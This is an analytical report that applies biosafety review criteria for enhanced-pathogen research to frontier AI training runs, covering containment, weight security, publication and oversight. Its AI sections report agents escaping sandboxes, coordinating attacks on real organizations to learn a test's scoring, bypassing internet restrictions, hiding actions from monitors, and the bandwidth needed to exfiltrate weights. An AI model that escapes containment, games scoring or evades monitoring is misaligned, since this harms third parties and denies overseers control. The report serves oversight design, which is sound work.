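An applicant who writes "BSL-3" has described much of the laboratory, because the term refers to a standard set of containment measures. NIH's draft form has a separate box for "BSL-3 enhanced", and an institution that ticks it must describe the enhancements. A reviewer can take the standard measures as known and concentrate on what the applicant has added or changed.

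Reviewers can also check some claims against inspections. The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024, when 230 organizations were registered with it to hold listed pathogens. In 2025 it issued 164 final inspection reports, on average within 19 business days. A laboratory outside the program was to attest that its facility was properly certified and supply any supporting documents it had, which is weaker evidence. The Congressional Research Service found no overarching federal biosafety law with enforceable penalties beyond this program.

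This spares reviewers from designing a safe laboratory from first principles each time, but it doesn't show that the chosen biosafety level is right for the new organism.

### Vaccines and drugs against the product

Most of the plan concerns keeping the pathogen inside the laboratory, but medical countermeasures can still help if it gets out. HHS allowed reviewers to ask for existing evidence that these countermeasures would work against the enhanced pathogen, or for experiments to test whether they would.

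The 2024 menu placed this check before the research began, when the product didn't exist. Researchers would have to test the parent strain or a close relative, and the result would be least reliable if the experiment might change how the pathogen responds to the vaccine or drug. Testing the product itself requires making it first, so a cautious reviewer could approve making a small amount for that test and hold back approval for everything else.

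A countermeasure also has to reach people. U.S. officials told institutions to consider whether vaccines and drugs were widely available and what the health system would need to do to give them. Enough doses for ten laboratory workers would protect them and perhaps prevent an outbreak, but would do little for a city after an outbreak had begun.

### What accident records show

The Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases in 2024. It counts any worker exposure or escape past the primary barriers as a release. Employers gave 945 people medical checks or treatment, and none of the releases made anyone ill. In 2023, the program received 215 such reports and recorded one exposure that led to illness. It has recorded no deaths among laboratory workers and no illness among the public from work in regulated laboratories since it began in 2003.

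These figures are evidence that layered precautions work. Barriers failed fairly often, and the later layers, or luck, nearly always prevented illness.

However, 876 of the 945 people worked for organizations that were not registered with the program. Such organizations include hospital and diagnostic laboratories, where staff may open a patient's sample on an ordinary bench and learn only later what it contained. A good plan for handling dangerous organisms doesn't help people who don't know they are handling one. Similarly, CDC's 2014 anthrax lapse happened because staff thought the bacteria were dead.

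The record is also of limited use for judging enhanced PPPs. Many of the listed agents that laboratories identify most often, such as botulinum toxin and the bacteria that cause brucellosis and tularemia, rarely or never spread from person to person, so a worker exposed to one would be unlikely to start an outbreak. An enhanced PPP is by definition likely to spread, so a few exposures a year could be tolerable with those agents but unacceptable with enhanced PPPs. The program's count also leaves out any exposures that nobody noticed.

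NIH wants to collect better data. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* describes rules that require institutions to report significant accidents involving genetically engineered material within 30 days, and to report even a potential exposure at BSL-3 or BSL-4 immediately. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend oversight to biohazards in general, and to research that NIH does not fund if the institution receives any NIH money. Comments are open until 19 October 2026.

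The draft sets a deadline of 24 hours for notifying NIH of serious incidents and 30 days for a full report, according to CITI Program's summary. Anyone who wants to read a report must currently request it under the Freedom of Information Act. The proposed rules call for institutions to post all incident reports on their public websites, including reports of minor incidents that NIH never receives (NIH, 2026).

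The draft form requires a timeline, the protective equipment in use, the dates of relevant training, any departure from approved procedures, and the root cause. With enough completed forms, a reviewer could compare what plans specified with how they failed. NIH also proposes a national center to analyze accidents and near misses. It would not punish an institution for a near miss reported voluntarily if nothing escaped into the environment and nobody was infected.

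### Containing a model while it trains

During reinforcement learning with tools, the model's output includes commands that computers carry out. Developers usually run those commands in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other systems. Containment here means limiting what the model can affect, not preventing theft of its weights, which is a security problem.

For the imagined twelve-week run, a containment plan would need at least four parts.

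| Part | What the developer should state | Evidence available before week one |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | Which outside systems the model can reach, and why its tasks require them | Attempts by the base model and human testers to reach anything else |
| Permissions | Which files, accounts and passwords its tools can use | A check that each permission covers only the intended task |
| Monitoring | Who or what watches the activity, how quickly, and what makes them stop the run | The share of staged violations caught, and the time taken to stop them |
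| Internal use | Which staff may use an unreleased checkpoint, on which systems, and after which tests | Written rules and a rehearsal with the base model |

A virologist can keep a virus behind barriers throughout an experiment, but a developer training a model to do office work has to give it a realistic setting to practice in. The developer can use mock companies and copies of websites. If these are too crude, the model learns less, which creates pressure to connect it to real systems.

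From week eight, the plan builds in that pressure by having staff use the model in their daily work, whereas a virologist would keep an enhanced virus contained throughout the experiment. Staff may give the model access to the company's code, possibly including the software that trains or monitors it.

### Three failures of containment in 2026

In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to METR to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

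A containment plan would have had to disclose how many agents would run at once, every channel through which they could communicate, and every route from the test to outside systems. It should also have stated what an agent might gain by leaving the sandbox. If METR is right, the agents attacked a real company to get information about their score, and a reviewer could have asked about that motive beforehand.

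On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests, some dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that malicious software from one model had run on 15 systems.

This case is closer to the anthrax lapse. If the tests were misconfigured, a plan that described the intended setup could still have looked adequate. A reviewer would have needed to know how staff confirmed, before each test, that the settings matched the description and that the targets were mock targets. The plan should also have named someone other than the test's builder to make that check.

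In the third incident, on 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a restriction on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), and said it would also pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they involved tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed U.S. government websites.

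A query to a chatbot does far less damage than a break-in, but in training, a breach can change the model. If the outside answer helps the agent score higher, training will make similar behavior more likely. A plan for that run would have had to state which connections the developer allowed, how often it tested the restriction, and what it would do with the results of any attempt that broke the rules. Discarding those results might be enough if staff noticed at once, but if they noticed a week later, they might have to return to an earlier checkpoint.

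In all three cases the developer or its evaluators were still testing or training the model, and the hazard did not depend on a customer misusing it. A review that begins when a company wants to release a product would come too late for such hazards.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy borrowed the idea of biosafety levels. It defined AI Safety Level 1 (ASL-1) for models with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, ASL-2 for those with early signs of dangerous capabilities, and ASL-3 for those that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or can act on their own to a limited extent. Higher levels were to be defined later. Three years before the incidents of 2026, the policy also drew a useful distinction between the risks of deploying a model and the risks of merely possessing one, which included the model escaping during internal use.

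Anthropic's AI Safety Level (ASL) scheme borrowed from biosafety levels the sensible principle that precautions should increase with danger. In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model required them. Its reasoning resembled the BSL-4 rule for a relative of a dangerous organism.

There is less agreement behind ASL-3 than its name suggests. It is Anthropic's standard for itself, whereas BSL-3 is a public standard, and the Federal Select Agent Program had 187 registered organizations with BSL-3 laboratories in 2022. Biosafety levels also cover the most dangerous known organisms, while in 2023 Anthropic had not yet worked out what ASL-4 would require. A developer can therefore train a model that approaches a level before anyone has designed the precautions for it.

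The levels also became much less binding in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy around risk reports and safety roadmaps. A laboratory without a BSL-4 facility is not supposed to do BSL-4 work, and Anthropic's pledge to pause had a similar effect until the company weakened it. By June, Anthropic was judging its models against thresholds for particular dangers, such as help with novel chemical or biological weapons, in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It does not appear to have announced that any model requires ASL-4. A reviewer should treat an ASL label as a claim to investigate and ask what measures are behind it.

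### Where the comparison breaks down

AI developers have no agreed containment standard that reviewers could assume, so every plan would have to describe its sandbox in full. Two developers could use the same word for very different arrangements. There is also no inspectorate. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit embedded outside evaluators, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026), but invited evaluators lack an inspector's power to suspend the work.

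There is also no general equivalent of a vaccine. For computer break-ins, the closest equivalent is repairing the faults a model could exploit before it can reach them. The developer could test the base model against repaired systems, much as a virologist might test a vaccine against a parent strain. Repairs would help only where system owners installed them, and they would not stop a model that deceives people or misuses permissions it already has.

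AI developers can shut down every copy of a model as long as it runs only on their own computers, whereas nobody can switch off a virus that has infected a city. This makes early detection more valuable in AI, provided that the model hasn't already copied itself elsewhere or caused damage that continues after it stops.

The hardest difference to plan for is that a capable model can search its containment for weak points, which a virus can't do. It can try one route after another, and hundreds of agents can share what they find. A filter that reliably stopped last year's model may fail against this year's, so a record of past success is weaker evidence of safety for a filter than for a laboratory cabinet.

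Developers can reply that biosafety was also built up after accidents, and that AI has had little time. This is partly true. The Congressional Research Service found that many biosafety and biosecurity rules were responses to specific events. CDC first released the biosafety manual in 1984, long after people began growing dangerous microbes in laboratories.

The history doesn't wholly support waiting, though. NIH wrote its first rules for genetic engineering in the 1970s, after scientists had voluntarily paused some experiments over dangers that were still hypothetical. AI developers already have actual accidents to learn from, and they have less time to learn. ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021) compares the manual's 2020 edition with the previous one, from 2009. A containment standard for AI that went eleven years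 without revision would be useless for most of that time. Without a standard, reviewers can't rely on accumulated experience, so they have reason to ask developers for more detail and more testing in each plan.

### Containment in the imagined run

P3CO's biosafety question applies unchanged to the twelve-week run. Reviewers can ask what could get out, what would stop it, and what staff would do if it did get out. Before week one, the developer can supply evidence about the barriers by instructing the base model to try to leave the sandbox, having human experts try as well, and staging violations to see whether the monitors catch them. The tests should include many agents working together if the training will. They should also use the same settings as the run, given what happened in Anthropic's tests.

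Like the developer's forecasts, this evidence would weaken as training went on. By week eight, the developer would be relying on barriers it had tested against a less capable version of the model, so it should repeat the tests on each new checkpoint before training continues. Having human experts attack the sandbox helps make up for this, but only while they are better at it than the model.

Reviewers could respond to poor results by limiting the number of agents, removing internet access, or refusing to approve tasks that need it. The containment part of the plan is therefore a useful counterpart to a biosafety plan, at least when approval is given in stages. The developer could offer much less on countermeasures, and a reviewer should give these little weight unless the plan names the systems at risk and shows that their owners have fixed them.

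The step in week eight deserves its own decision. Under NIH's draft policy, an institution would need NIH's approval the first time it asked to lower the containment level for organisms in the two most dangerous risk groups. Letting staff use an unfinished model in their daily work lowers its containment in much the same way. Besides requiring tests of that checkpoint, a reviewer could ask the developer to list every system the model would have access to and to block its access to the software that trains and monitors it.

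## Biosecurity plans and the release of results

Biosafety guards against accidents and biosecurity guards against deliberate theft or misuse, so a laboratory can follow its biosafety plan exactly and still lose a pathogen to a thief. CDC's accidental shipment of live anthrax in 2014 was a biosafety failure, while the smallpox vials in the FDA cold room were mainly a biosecurity failure. The vials belonged in a secure repository, as GAO noted, and nobody would have noticed a theft because nobody knew they were in the cold room.

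In its 2026 policy, the U.S. Government defines biosecurity to include protecting critical information as well as dangerous agents, so publishing a result can be a security matter. In 2017, HHS treated security and communication separately, in its fifth and sixth criteria.

### What a biosecurity plan covers

HHS told reviewers they could ask for extra biosecurity measures but did not list any. The most detailed list is in the rules of the Federal Select Agent Program. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005) requires each registered laboratory to write a security plan based on the risks at its site. The most dangerous agents, such as Ebola virus, are classed as Tier 1 and need more protection.

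| Part of the plan | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Physical access | Locked storage away from public areas; for Tier 1, at least three barriers, and guards or police who arrive within 15 minutes or before an intruder could get through |
| Inventory | A record of what is in long-term storage, where it is, and who removed or returned it; a full audit after a theft or loss, a move, or a change of lead investigator |
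| Staff | Government approval of each person after a security check, renewed at least every three years; for Tier 1, continuing checks by the employer as well |
| Transfers | Advance authorization and a registered recipient, who must alert regulators if a package is more than 48 hours late |
| Computer systems | Access limited to what each person's job requires, regular software updates, and protection against malicious code |
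| Losses | An immediate report to regulators and law enforcement, even if the laboratory has recovered the material |

A few agents need even more protection. Anyone with unescorted access to smallpox virus needs a Top Secret clearance, and the virus must be kept behind at least four barriers. Elsewhere, laboratories have some freedom. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Plan Guidance* (2012) describes the rules as performance-based, so a laboratory may use a different method if it gives the required protection. Laboratories must rehearse their security plans every year, and inspectors may arrive without notice.

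Staff checks matter because a trained employee can pass through every barrier. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army laboratory, had mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Inventory records also help, and the inventory section of the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Plan Guidance* recommends them to deter and detect insiders. But counting is a weaker safeguard for microbes than for a material like gold, because someone could take a trace too small to change the count and grow more from it.

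Much of this work was already done for the two avian influenza projects that HHS reviewed in 2018. The Department of Agriculture regulates that virus, and its security rule, *Security* in the Code of Federal Regulations, is almost identical to HHS's. The P3CO reviewers could start from a plan that the law already required and ask what the enhancement changed.

The Select Agent Program and P3CO each covered some research that the other did not. The Select Agent Program works from a list, and a dangerous new pathogen may not be on it. SARS-CoV-2 is not listed, and officials told GAO this is partly because listing a newly emerged virus would burden the laboratories that diagnose and treat patients. For an enhanced version of an unlisted virus, the P3CO mitigation plan might have been the main federal check on security. The Select Agent Program applies regardless of who funds the research, so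 it covers private laboratories that P3CO did not.

### What "responsibly communicated" meant

HHS expected researchers to communicate their results responsibly "in order to realize their potential benefit". An applicant could not meet this criterion just by promising secrecy, because an experiment justified as a way to improve surveillance or vaccines could do so only if someone outside the laboratory learned the results.

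HHS never explained how to release results safely. Inglesby and Lipsitch complained in 2020 that the framework did not define responsible communication, although NIH generally requires open publication and a published genetic sequence would help others rebuild the pathogen. HHS might have approved the first laboratory because it was unusually secure, but HHS could not control where other scientists repeated the work. Some journals also require authors to share materials on request, which could mean sending out the enhanced pathogen itself. Inglesby and Lipsitch wanted laboratories to share materials only with recipients who had a demonstrated need and the right permits.

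They also saw a danger in secrecy. If a defense agency funded such work as classified research, other countries might wonder what it was for.

### The fight over the H5N1 papers

HHS had reason to ask about publication before an experiment began. In 2011, the government faced the question only after the two H5N1 studies had been finished and submitted to journals, Fouchier's to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. It asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice, and in December the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The advice was not binding, but both journals held the papers back.

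The board argued that if the journals withheld the details and the danger turned out to be small, they could still publish them later, but that nobody could withdraw the details once they were out. Occupational Health & Safety recalled in 2013 that terrorism was the main public fear. Some critics worried more about well-meaning scientists repeating the work in worse laboratories.

Supporters of publication replied that health officials needed to know which genetic changes to look for, particularly in countries where H5N1 was infecting birds and people. Those countries had supplied virus samples and could reasonably expect to see what scientists had learned from them. The information had also begun to spread, because Fouchier had presented his findings at a conference and reviewers had read the manuscripts.

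The board had hoped that officials could give the details only to people who needed them. This proved hard to arrange, because someone would have had to decide which flu researchers qualified and then trust all of them to keep the secret. Export law made it harder, because US rules generally exempt openly published research but may require a license to send technical details privately to foreigners. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export license before he could send his revised paper to *Science*.

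In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favored full publication after a delay. The board met again in late March to consider revised manuscripts. This time it voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The revisions had made clear that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets when it spread through the air than many people had assumed. Members also heard more about the research's value for surveillance, and they no longer had a workable way to share the details selectively. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

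Only some of the board's reasons for the reversal support describing it as a victory for openness, as some accounts do. New evidence about the virus was a good reason to change the advice. The lack of a system for restricted sharing was a reason to build one before the next case, but it does not show that the details were harmless. No misuse of the papers seems to have come to light since, but a would-be attacker would be unlikely to disclose having read them.

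### Planning publication before the experiment

The U.S. government's 2024 guidance described communication plans as more effective at the proposal stage than at publication. By the time a paper is ready to publish, the scientist has a career interest in it, and colleagues may have copies.

The guidance offered five options:

- publish everything;
- publish with an explanation of the benefits and of the precautions taken;
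- publish most of the work but remove the worrying details or put them behind access controls;
- share the results only with named parties;
- share nothing.

A laboratory could also delay publication until an agreed condition significantly reduced the risk. This is more useful than an open-ended delay because the researchers know what has to happen first. Institutions then had to check whether they could enforce their choice and whether it created new problems. For example, a heavily cut paper might cause more public alarm than a complete one. A footnote warned about export law, which had been the obstacle in 2012.

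In 2026, the U.S. Government said that the safeguards in a mitigation plan can include telling journal publishers before submission that a paper involves potential DGOF research. Early notice lets an editor find a security reviewer before the manuscript circulates. If a journal asks, authors must describe their precautions, any limits their funding placed on information, and their institution's review.

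This safeguard is limited because the policy can only suggest that editors consider stricter review, and many journals are outside the United States. Inglesby and Lipsitch had proposed a stronger rule, that journals consider such a paper only if its authors submit the full risk-benefit review, including any dissents. Telling an editor also achieves little if the authors have already posted the manuscript online, as the Boston University team did.

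### Why theft and publication have the same effect on weights

In virology, someone who reads a paper describing how to make a virus still needs skill, equipment and materials to follow the instructions, whereas someone who steals a vial already has the virus. The Select Agent rules reflect this difference, since they cover genetic material that can give rise to a listed virus but not a sequence printed in a journal.

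A complete description of AI weights, by contrast, is a working copy, because the weights are a list of numbers. Someone who steals the file gets the same thing as someone who downloads it after a public release. The computers needed to run the model can be expensive, but anyone can rent them.

A developer loses control of a model whether it is stolen or published. The developer can no longer monitor use, block a dangerous customer or correct a fault in every copy, and users can train away the model's refusals for a small fraction of what the model cost to train. Publication also benefits researchers and defenders, whereas a thief might keep the model for one government or criminal group.

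In 2024, the U.S. government suggested that researchers voluntarily choose between full, partial and no publication for software that could help design a dangerous pathogen. The suggestion covered models and datasets as well as findings.

### Weight security as an item in a training plan

Before the imagined twelve-week run, the developer could first list everyone who has access to the weights. The Select Agent rules count people as having access if they could gain possession of an agent, even if they never handle it. By that standard, administrators who could grant themselves permission to copy the weights belong on the list, but most of the staff who use the model from week eight do not, provided they can only send it requests.

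The plan would also need an inventory of copies. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because the developer keeps sending updated weights to the many machines where the model attempts its tasks. If the developer also saves one checkpoint a day, it will have 84 by the end of the run. An old checkpoint could sit forgotten on a disk, like the vials in the cold room. The plan should state where checkpoints are stored and when staff will delete them.

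Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory can't reveal a theft. Limiting outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights is a partial remedy, because the files are large. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief could copy it in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer limits total outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, the same theft takes more than 18 days, which gives monitors time to notice. A thief could finish sooner by compressing the weights, and the limit does not stop someone from carrying out a disk.

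For the level of protection, the plan could use the scale in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND, a research institute, defined five security levels by the attacker that each should defeat:

1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers making opportunistic attempts;
3. criminal syndicates and insiders;
4. the routine operations of the most capable states;
5. those states' highest-priority operations.

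A level on RAND's security scale is more informative than a promise of "industry-leading security" because a reviewer can see which attackers the developer does not expect to stop. RAND thought that reaching the fifth level would take years of work and help from national security agencies.

Developers have made commitments of this kind. The protections that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 included limits on outgoing traffic and a rule that two people must authorize certain access. They were aimed at criminals and other non-state attackers, except the most sophisticated. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommended roughly RAND's second security level for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, and the fourth for models that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development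 as well as at release for models that reach its Critical threshold. Under the European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice, developers should name the attackers they intend to resist.

All of these developers set their own targets, and outsiders have little way to check whether those targets are met. The European code also allows five days to report a serious security breach such as stolen weights, whereas a pathogen laboratory must report a missing vial immediately.

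A developer has to secure the weights from the start of training at the level needed for the most capable model it expects to produce, so its security plan depends on its forecast of the model's capabilities. If it waited until week twelve to see how dangerous the model was before improving security, a thief could already have copied the week-eleven checkpoint. Hiring guards, replacing equipment and rewriting access systems may also take longer than the whole run.

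### Open-weight release

Some developers publish their models' weights. This is the hardest case for the communication criterion, because the same release would spread both the benefits and the hazard.

Releasing a model's weights openly has considerable benefits. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Small firms and poorer countries can adapt it without the developer's permission. Outside scientists can examine the weights, which they can't do through a website that only returns answers. They may find faults that the developer missed or chose not to disclose. Open release also prevents a few companies from deciding who may use the technology.

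The main objection to releasing a model for download is that the developer can't reverse a mistake. If someone discovers six months after release that the model can help with a serious attack, the developer can take down the download page but can't recall the copies people already have. The advisory board had the same worry about the H5N1 papers in 2011, though a reader of those papers still had to make the virus.

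There are options between full release and withholding for models, as there are for papers. In 2019, OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages, starting with a small version and publishing the largest nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Restricted sharing has worked less well. Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. The advisory board's doubts about sharing secrets with a large group of scientists seem to apply to weights too.

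A developer can also reasonably ask what its release would add beyond the models that anyone can already download. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months. These estimates are about a year old, and a single strong release could change them, so a plan would need a current comparison for each dangerous capability.

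A developer whose finished model will be weaker than existing open models adds little danger by publishing it. Publishing a frontier model would give everyone, including attackers, a capability some months before they would otherwise have had it. Withholding the model for those months is valuable if defenders can use the time to repair vulnerable software. But securing the weights may only delay attackers' access if another developer will soon publish an equal model.

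The European code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model's capabilities are inferior to those of a model already available for download. Developers therefore don't have to protect capabilities that attackers can get for free. But when one company releases a model for download, it can lower the security required of many others, so a reviewer should count that effect as part of the risk of release.

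Developers can gather good evidence about the risks of releasing a model, but mostly after training it. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to imitate what a malicious user might do. It found that this version still fell short of its High capability level and added little to what existing open models could do. Testing the ordinary model, with its refusals intact, would have shown much less about what such a user could achieve.

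### How the two elements fare under the test

Weight security passes all three parts of the test for a meaningful analogue. A reviewer can ask who could steal the product and how anyone would know, just as for a virus. The developer can answer with evidence before the run starts, because the base model is already on systems that testers can attack, for instance by trying to smuggle out a decoy file the size of the weights. If they succeed, the reviewer can delay the run until the developer has fixed the weakness. This evidence stays accurate longer than most of the file because it concerns buildings, permissions and networks more than the behavior of an unfinished model. The main exception is a model that becomes good enough at hacking to help steal its own weights, which is a reason to repeat the tests during the run.

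The communication criterion carries over less fully, because HHS assumed that society would benefit from learning the results, whereas most of the benefit of an AI model comes from using it, which customers can do without the weights. The part about findings carries over more easily. A developer can promise to publish its safety tests and to tell other companies about new dangers, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

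Before training, the developer can make only a conditional commitment about releasing the weights. It might promise not to release them until outside testers have retrained the finished model for harmful uses and compared it with the best open model available at the time. A reviewer could make that promise a condition of the run and refuse a plan that commits to releasing the weights regardless of the results. Strong security during the run is worthwhile even if the developer intends to publish the weights in week thirteen, because it keeps open the option not to.

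## The competence of the investigator and the institution

A security plan works only if people carry it out, even at night and when it delays the research. Under its fifth criterion, HHS wanted the investigator and the institution to have "demonstrated capacity and commitment" and to be able to respond rapidly when something went wrong.

The investigator and the institution both had to qualify, so a well-run university could not make up for a careless virologist, or the reverse. The word "demonstrated" meant that a promise to become competent after receiving the grant was not enough. On a plain reading, it applies to capacity and commitment but not to the ability to respond to accidents, perhaps because a laboratory that has never had a serious accident has no response to show.

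### Evidence for capacity, response and commitment

Capacity is the easiest of these to document. Training records show who has practiced which procedures, and inspection reports show whether the ventilation and locks worked when they were inspected. Minutes of the institution's biosafety committee may show whether its members asked hard questions or approved everything quickly. A reviewer can check this evidence, though it goes out of date as staff leave and equipment ages.

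A laboratory's emergency plan describes how it intends to respond rapidly, and drills test whether its staff can do so. A past incident is better evidence if the record shows when the exposure happened, when someone noticed it, when the worker got treatment, and when the institution told the authorities. The time of exposure matters because a laboratory that reports every exposure within an hour of noticing it may still take a month to notice one.

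Commitment is much harder to document, because promises are easy to write and nearly every page of a file contains one. Reviewers want to know what the institution will do when safety conflicts with another goal, such as publishing before a rival, but that conflict usually hasn't arisen when the institution applies. In the Wisconsin dispute, the funding agency's staff accused the university of neglecting precautions that Kawaoka had already promised.

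The best evidence of commitment is therefore a past choice the institution made against its own interests, such as abandoning an experiment and losing a paper, or reporting an exposure that nobody else would have discovered. A clean accident record is ambiguous because the laboratory may have been careful or lucky, or may not have reported its accidents. Reviewers who simply count incidents will favor institutions that don't report them.

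HHS left institutions to work out much of this for themselves. NSABB's 2022 draft found that P3CO gave local review too small a role, although investigators and institutions know the work best. It recommended that the government spell out their responsibilities and that local compliance offices get more resources. The draft also warned that unclear requirements might deter scientists from important research or from specializing in certain pathogens. That would work against a competence criterion, since it could drive away people with the relevant experience.

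### Names, signatures and a committee

The 2026 policy makes it much clearer who is answerable for a project. The U.S. Government requires a written statement about DGOF research from the investigator, an official's certification of the application, and the names and affiliations of key personnel, including foreign collaborators. The investigator must tell the funding agency if those people, their institutions or the aims of the research change. Key personnel must also disclose all non-federal support for their research, including materials and other in-kind help. These disclosures can reveal a sponsor with an interest in the result, or a second project competing for the same staff.

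The institution's review committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise in the life sciences. None may have a conflict of interest with the research under review, and the government encourages institutions to include local residents and members of the biosafety committee. The committee checks at least once a year that the investigator is following the mitigation plan, and researchers must take annual training. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, investigators have to keep evaluating their work after they submit the proposal.

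These requirements help with commitment in one way, because a person who signs a deliberately false statement can face penalties. They do less to show competence. A list of key personnel doesn't show whether anyone on it can handle an infected animal safely, and a record of annual training may show only that people attended. Five experts could meet the rule and still be reluctant to obstruct a well-funded colleague.

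The policy's most explicit test of institutional capacity applies abroad, where an agency must assess whether a foreign institution can provide adequate oversight before funding certain risky research. For potential DGOF research in the United States, the new government-wide review body could reasonably bring back the fifth criterion from 2017 when it writes its own criteria.

### Judging a person and judging an institution

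A reviewer can learn a good deal about a scientist from training, past experiments and colleagues' accounts, but that scientist may be ill, distracted or employed elsewhere by the time the hazardous step takes place. An institution lasts longer, and it owns the building, employs the safety staff and can send someone to deal with an accident when the investigator is away.

An institution's record combines the records of laboratories that may have little in common. A university could have an excellent inspection history because most of its groups do routine work, while the one group that wants to enhance a virus has just replaced half its staff. The institution also has a financial stake because it shares in grant income.

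HHS required both the investigator and the institution to qualify. Under the 2026 policy, a violation by someone who receives funding may also count as a violation by their employer. This gives the employer a reason to supervise its most successful scientists.

### Who is the investigator in a training run?

Hundreds of people may contribute to a frontier training run. One team prepares the tasks, another maintains the computers, and others test checkpoints or watch for intrusions. AI agents may write some of the code and analyze the results. No one person understands the whole run as well as a virologist understands an experiment.

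The strongest reason to assess the company is that it has the power to stop the computers, revoke access and notify victims in an emergency. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model. For example, the company's monitors might cover only some of the places where staff use the model, and testing the model alone would not reveal this.

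A reviewer may learn little from assessing a company as a whole. A strong record in protecting weights is little evidence of the competence of the team that configures hacking tests. The sandbox can also go unchecked if every team assumes that another one is responsible for it. A new company founded by experienced engineers would have no corporate record to assess.

A reviewer could assess the company and also require it to name a few people. The plan for the twelve-week run might name the person leading it, the person who confirms the sandbox settings, and, for every hour, someone on call who can stop training without permission. A senior official would certify the plan, as at a research institution, and the developer would report any change in who holds these roles.

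AI agents don't fit this arrangement. The 2026 pathogen policy defines key personnel as individuals who contribute to the science in a substantive, measurable way. An agent that writes training code contributes in that way, but it can't meaningfully sign a statement or lose its eligibility for a grant. It would be better to list each agent system with its permissions and the employee responsible for its work.

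Even that could be difficult to enforce. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that outside researchers found a possible way for the company's Codex coding agents to get around security limits and act with their users' full permissions. If an agent did this, investigators might have trouble telling its actions from the employee's.

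### Evidence a reviewer could use now

Published safety frameworks are the easiest evidence to obtain. They show which dangers a developer has considered and what it promises to do about them. They are weak evidence of commitment, because a company can rewrite its own framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026. A reviewer can still use an older version to compare what the company promised with what it did.

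Incident records are more informative, but they depend on how thoroughly a developer searches for incidents. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The company was spending more than US$500,000 a day, and using about 7,000 specialized chips, to search roughly 50 petabytes of data for more incidents. A competitor that had never searched could report no incidents and look safer. Anthropic did search, and told the same inquiry that it had found no comparable breach of an Australian government website. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts. A reviewer should therefore ask what a developer searched as well as how many incidents it found.

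External assessments can correct some of this. The pilot review at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026, with one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They worked on company devices that never left the premises, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring system. This finding is direct evidence about capacity, and a published framework is unlikely to have included it.

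OpenAI said it had patched the faults affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

An Illinois law, SB 315, will require independent audits from 2028. That would be a considerable change, because developers can decline most of the outside scrutiny described above. The requirement will come too late for anyone reviewing a training run in 2026 or 2027.

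### What happened to the September promises

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 would have access comparable to an employee's. They could provide rare evidence of commitment by seeing how staff deal with a warning when a deadline is close. On 29 September, the leaders of several AI companies also signed an accord at the White House, pledging to use independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and does not provide an inspector.

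The companies and the evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their editorial independence. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quoted unnamed people who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It would let evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but kept a right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

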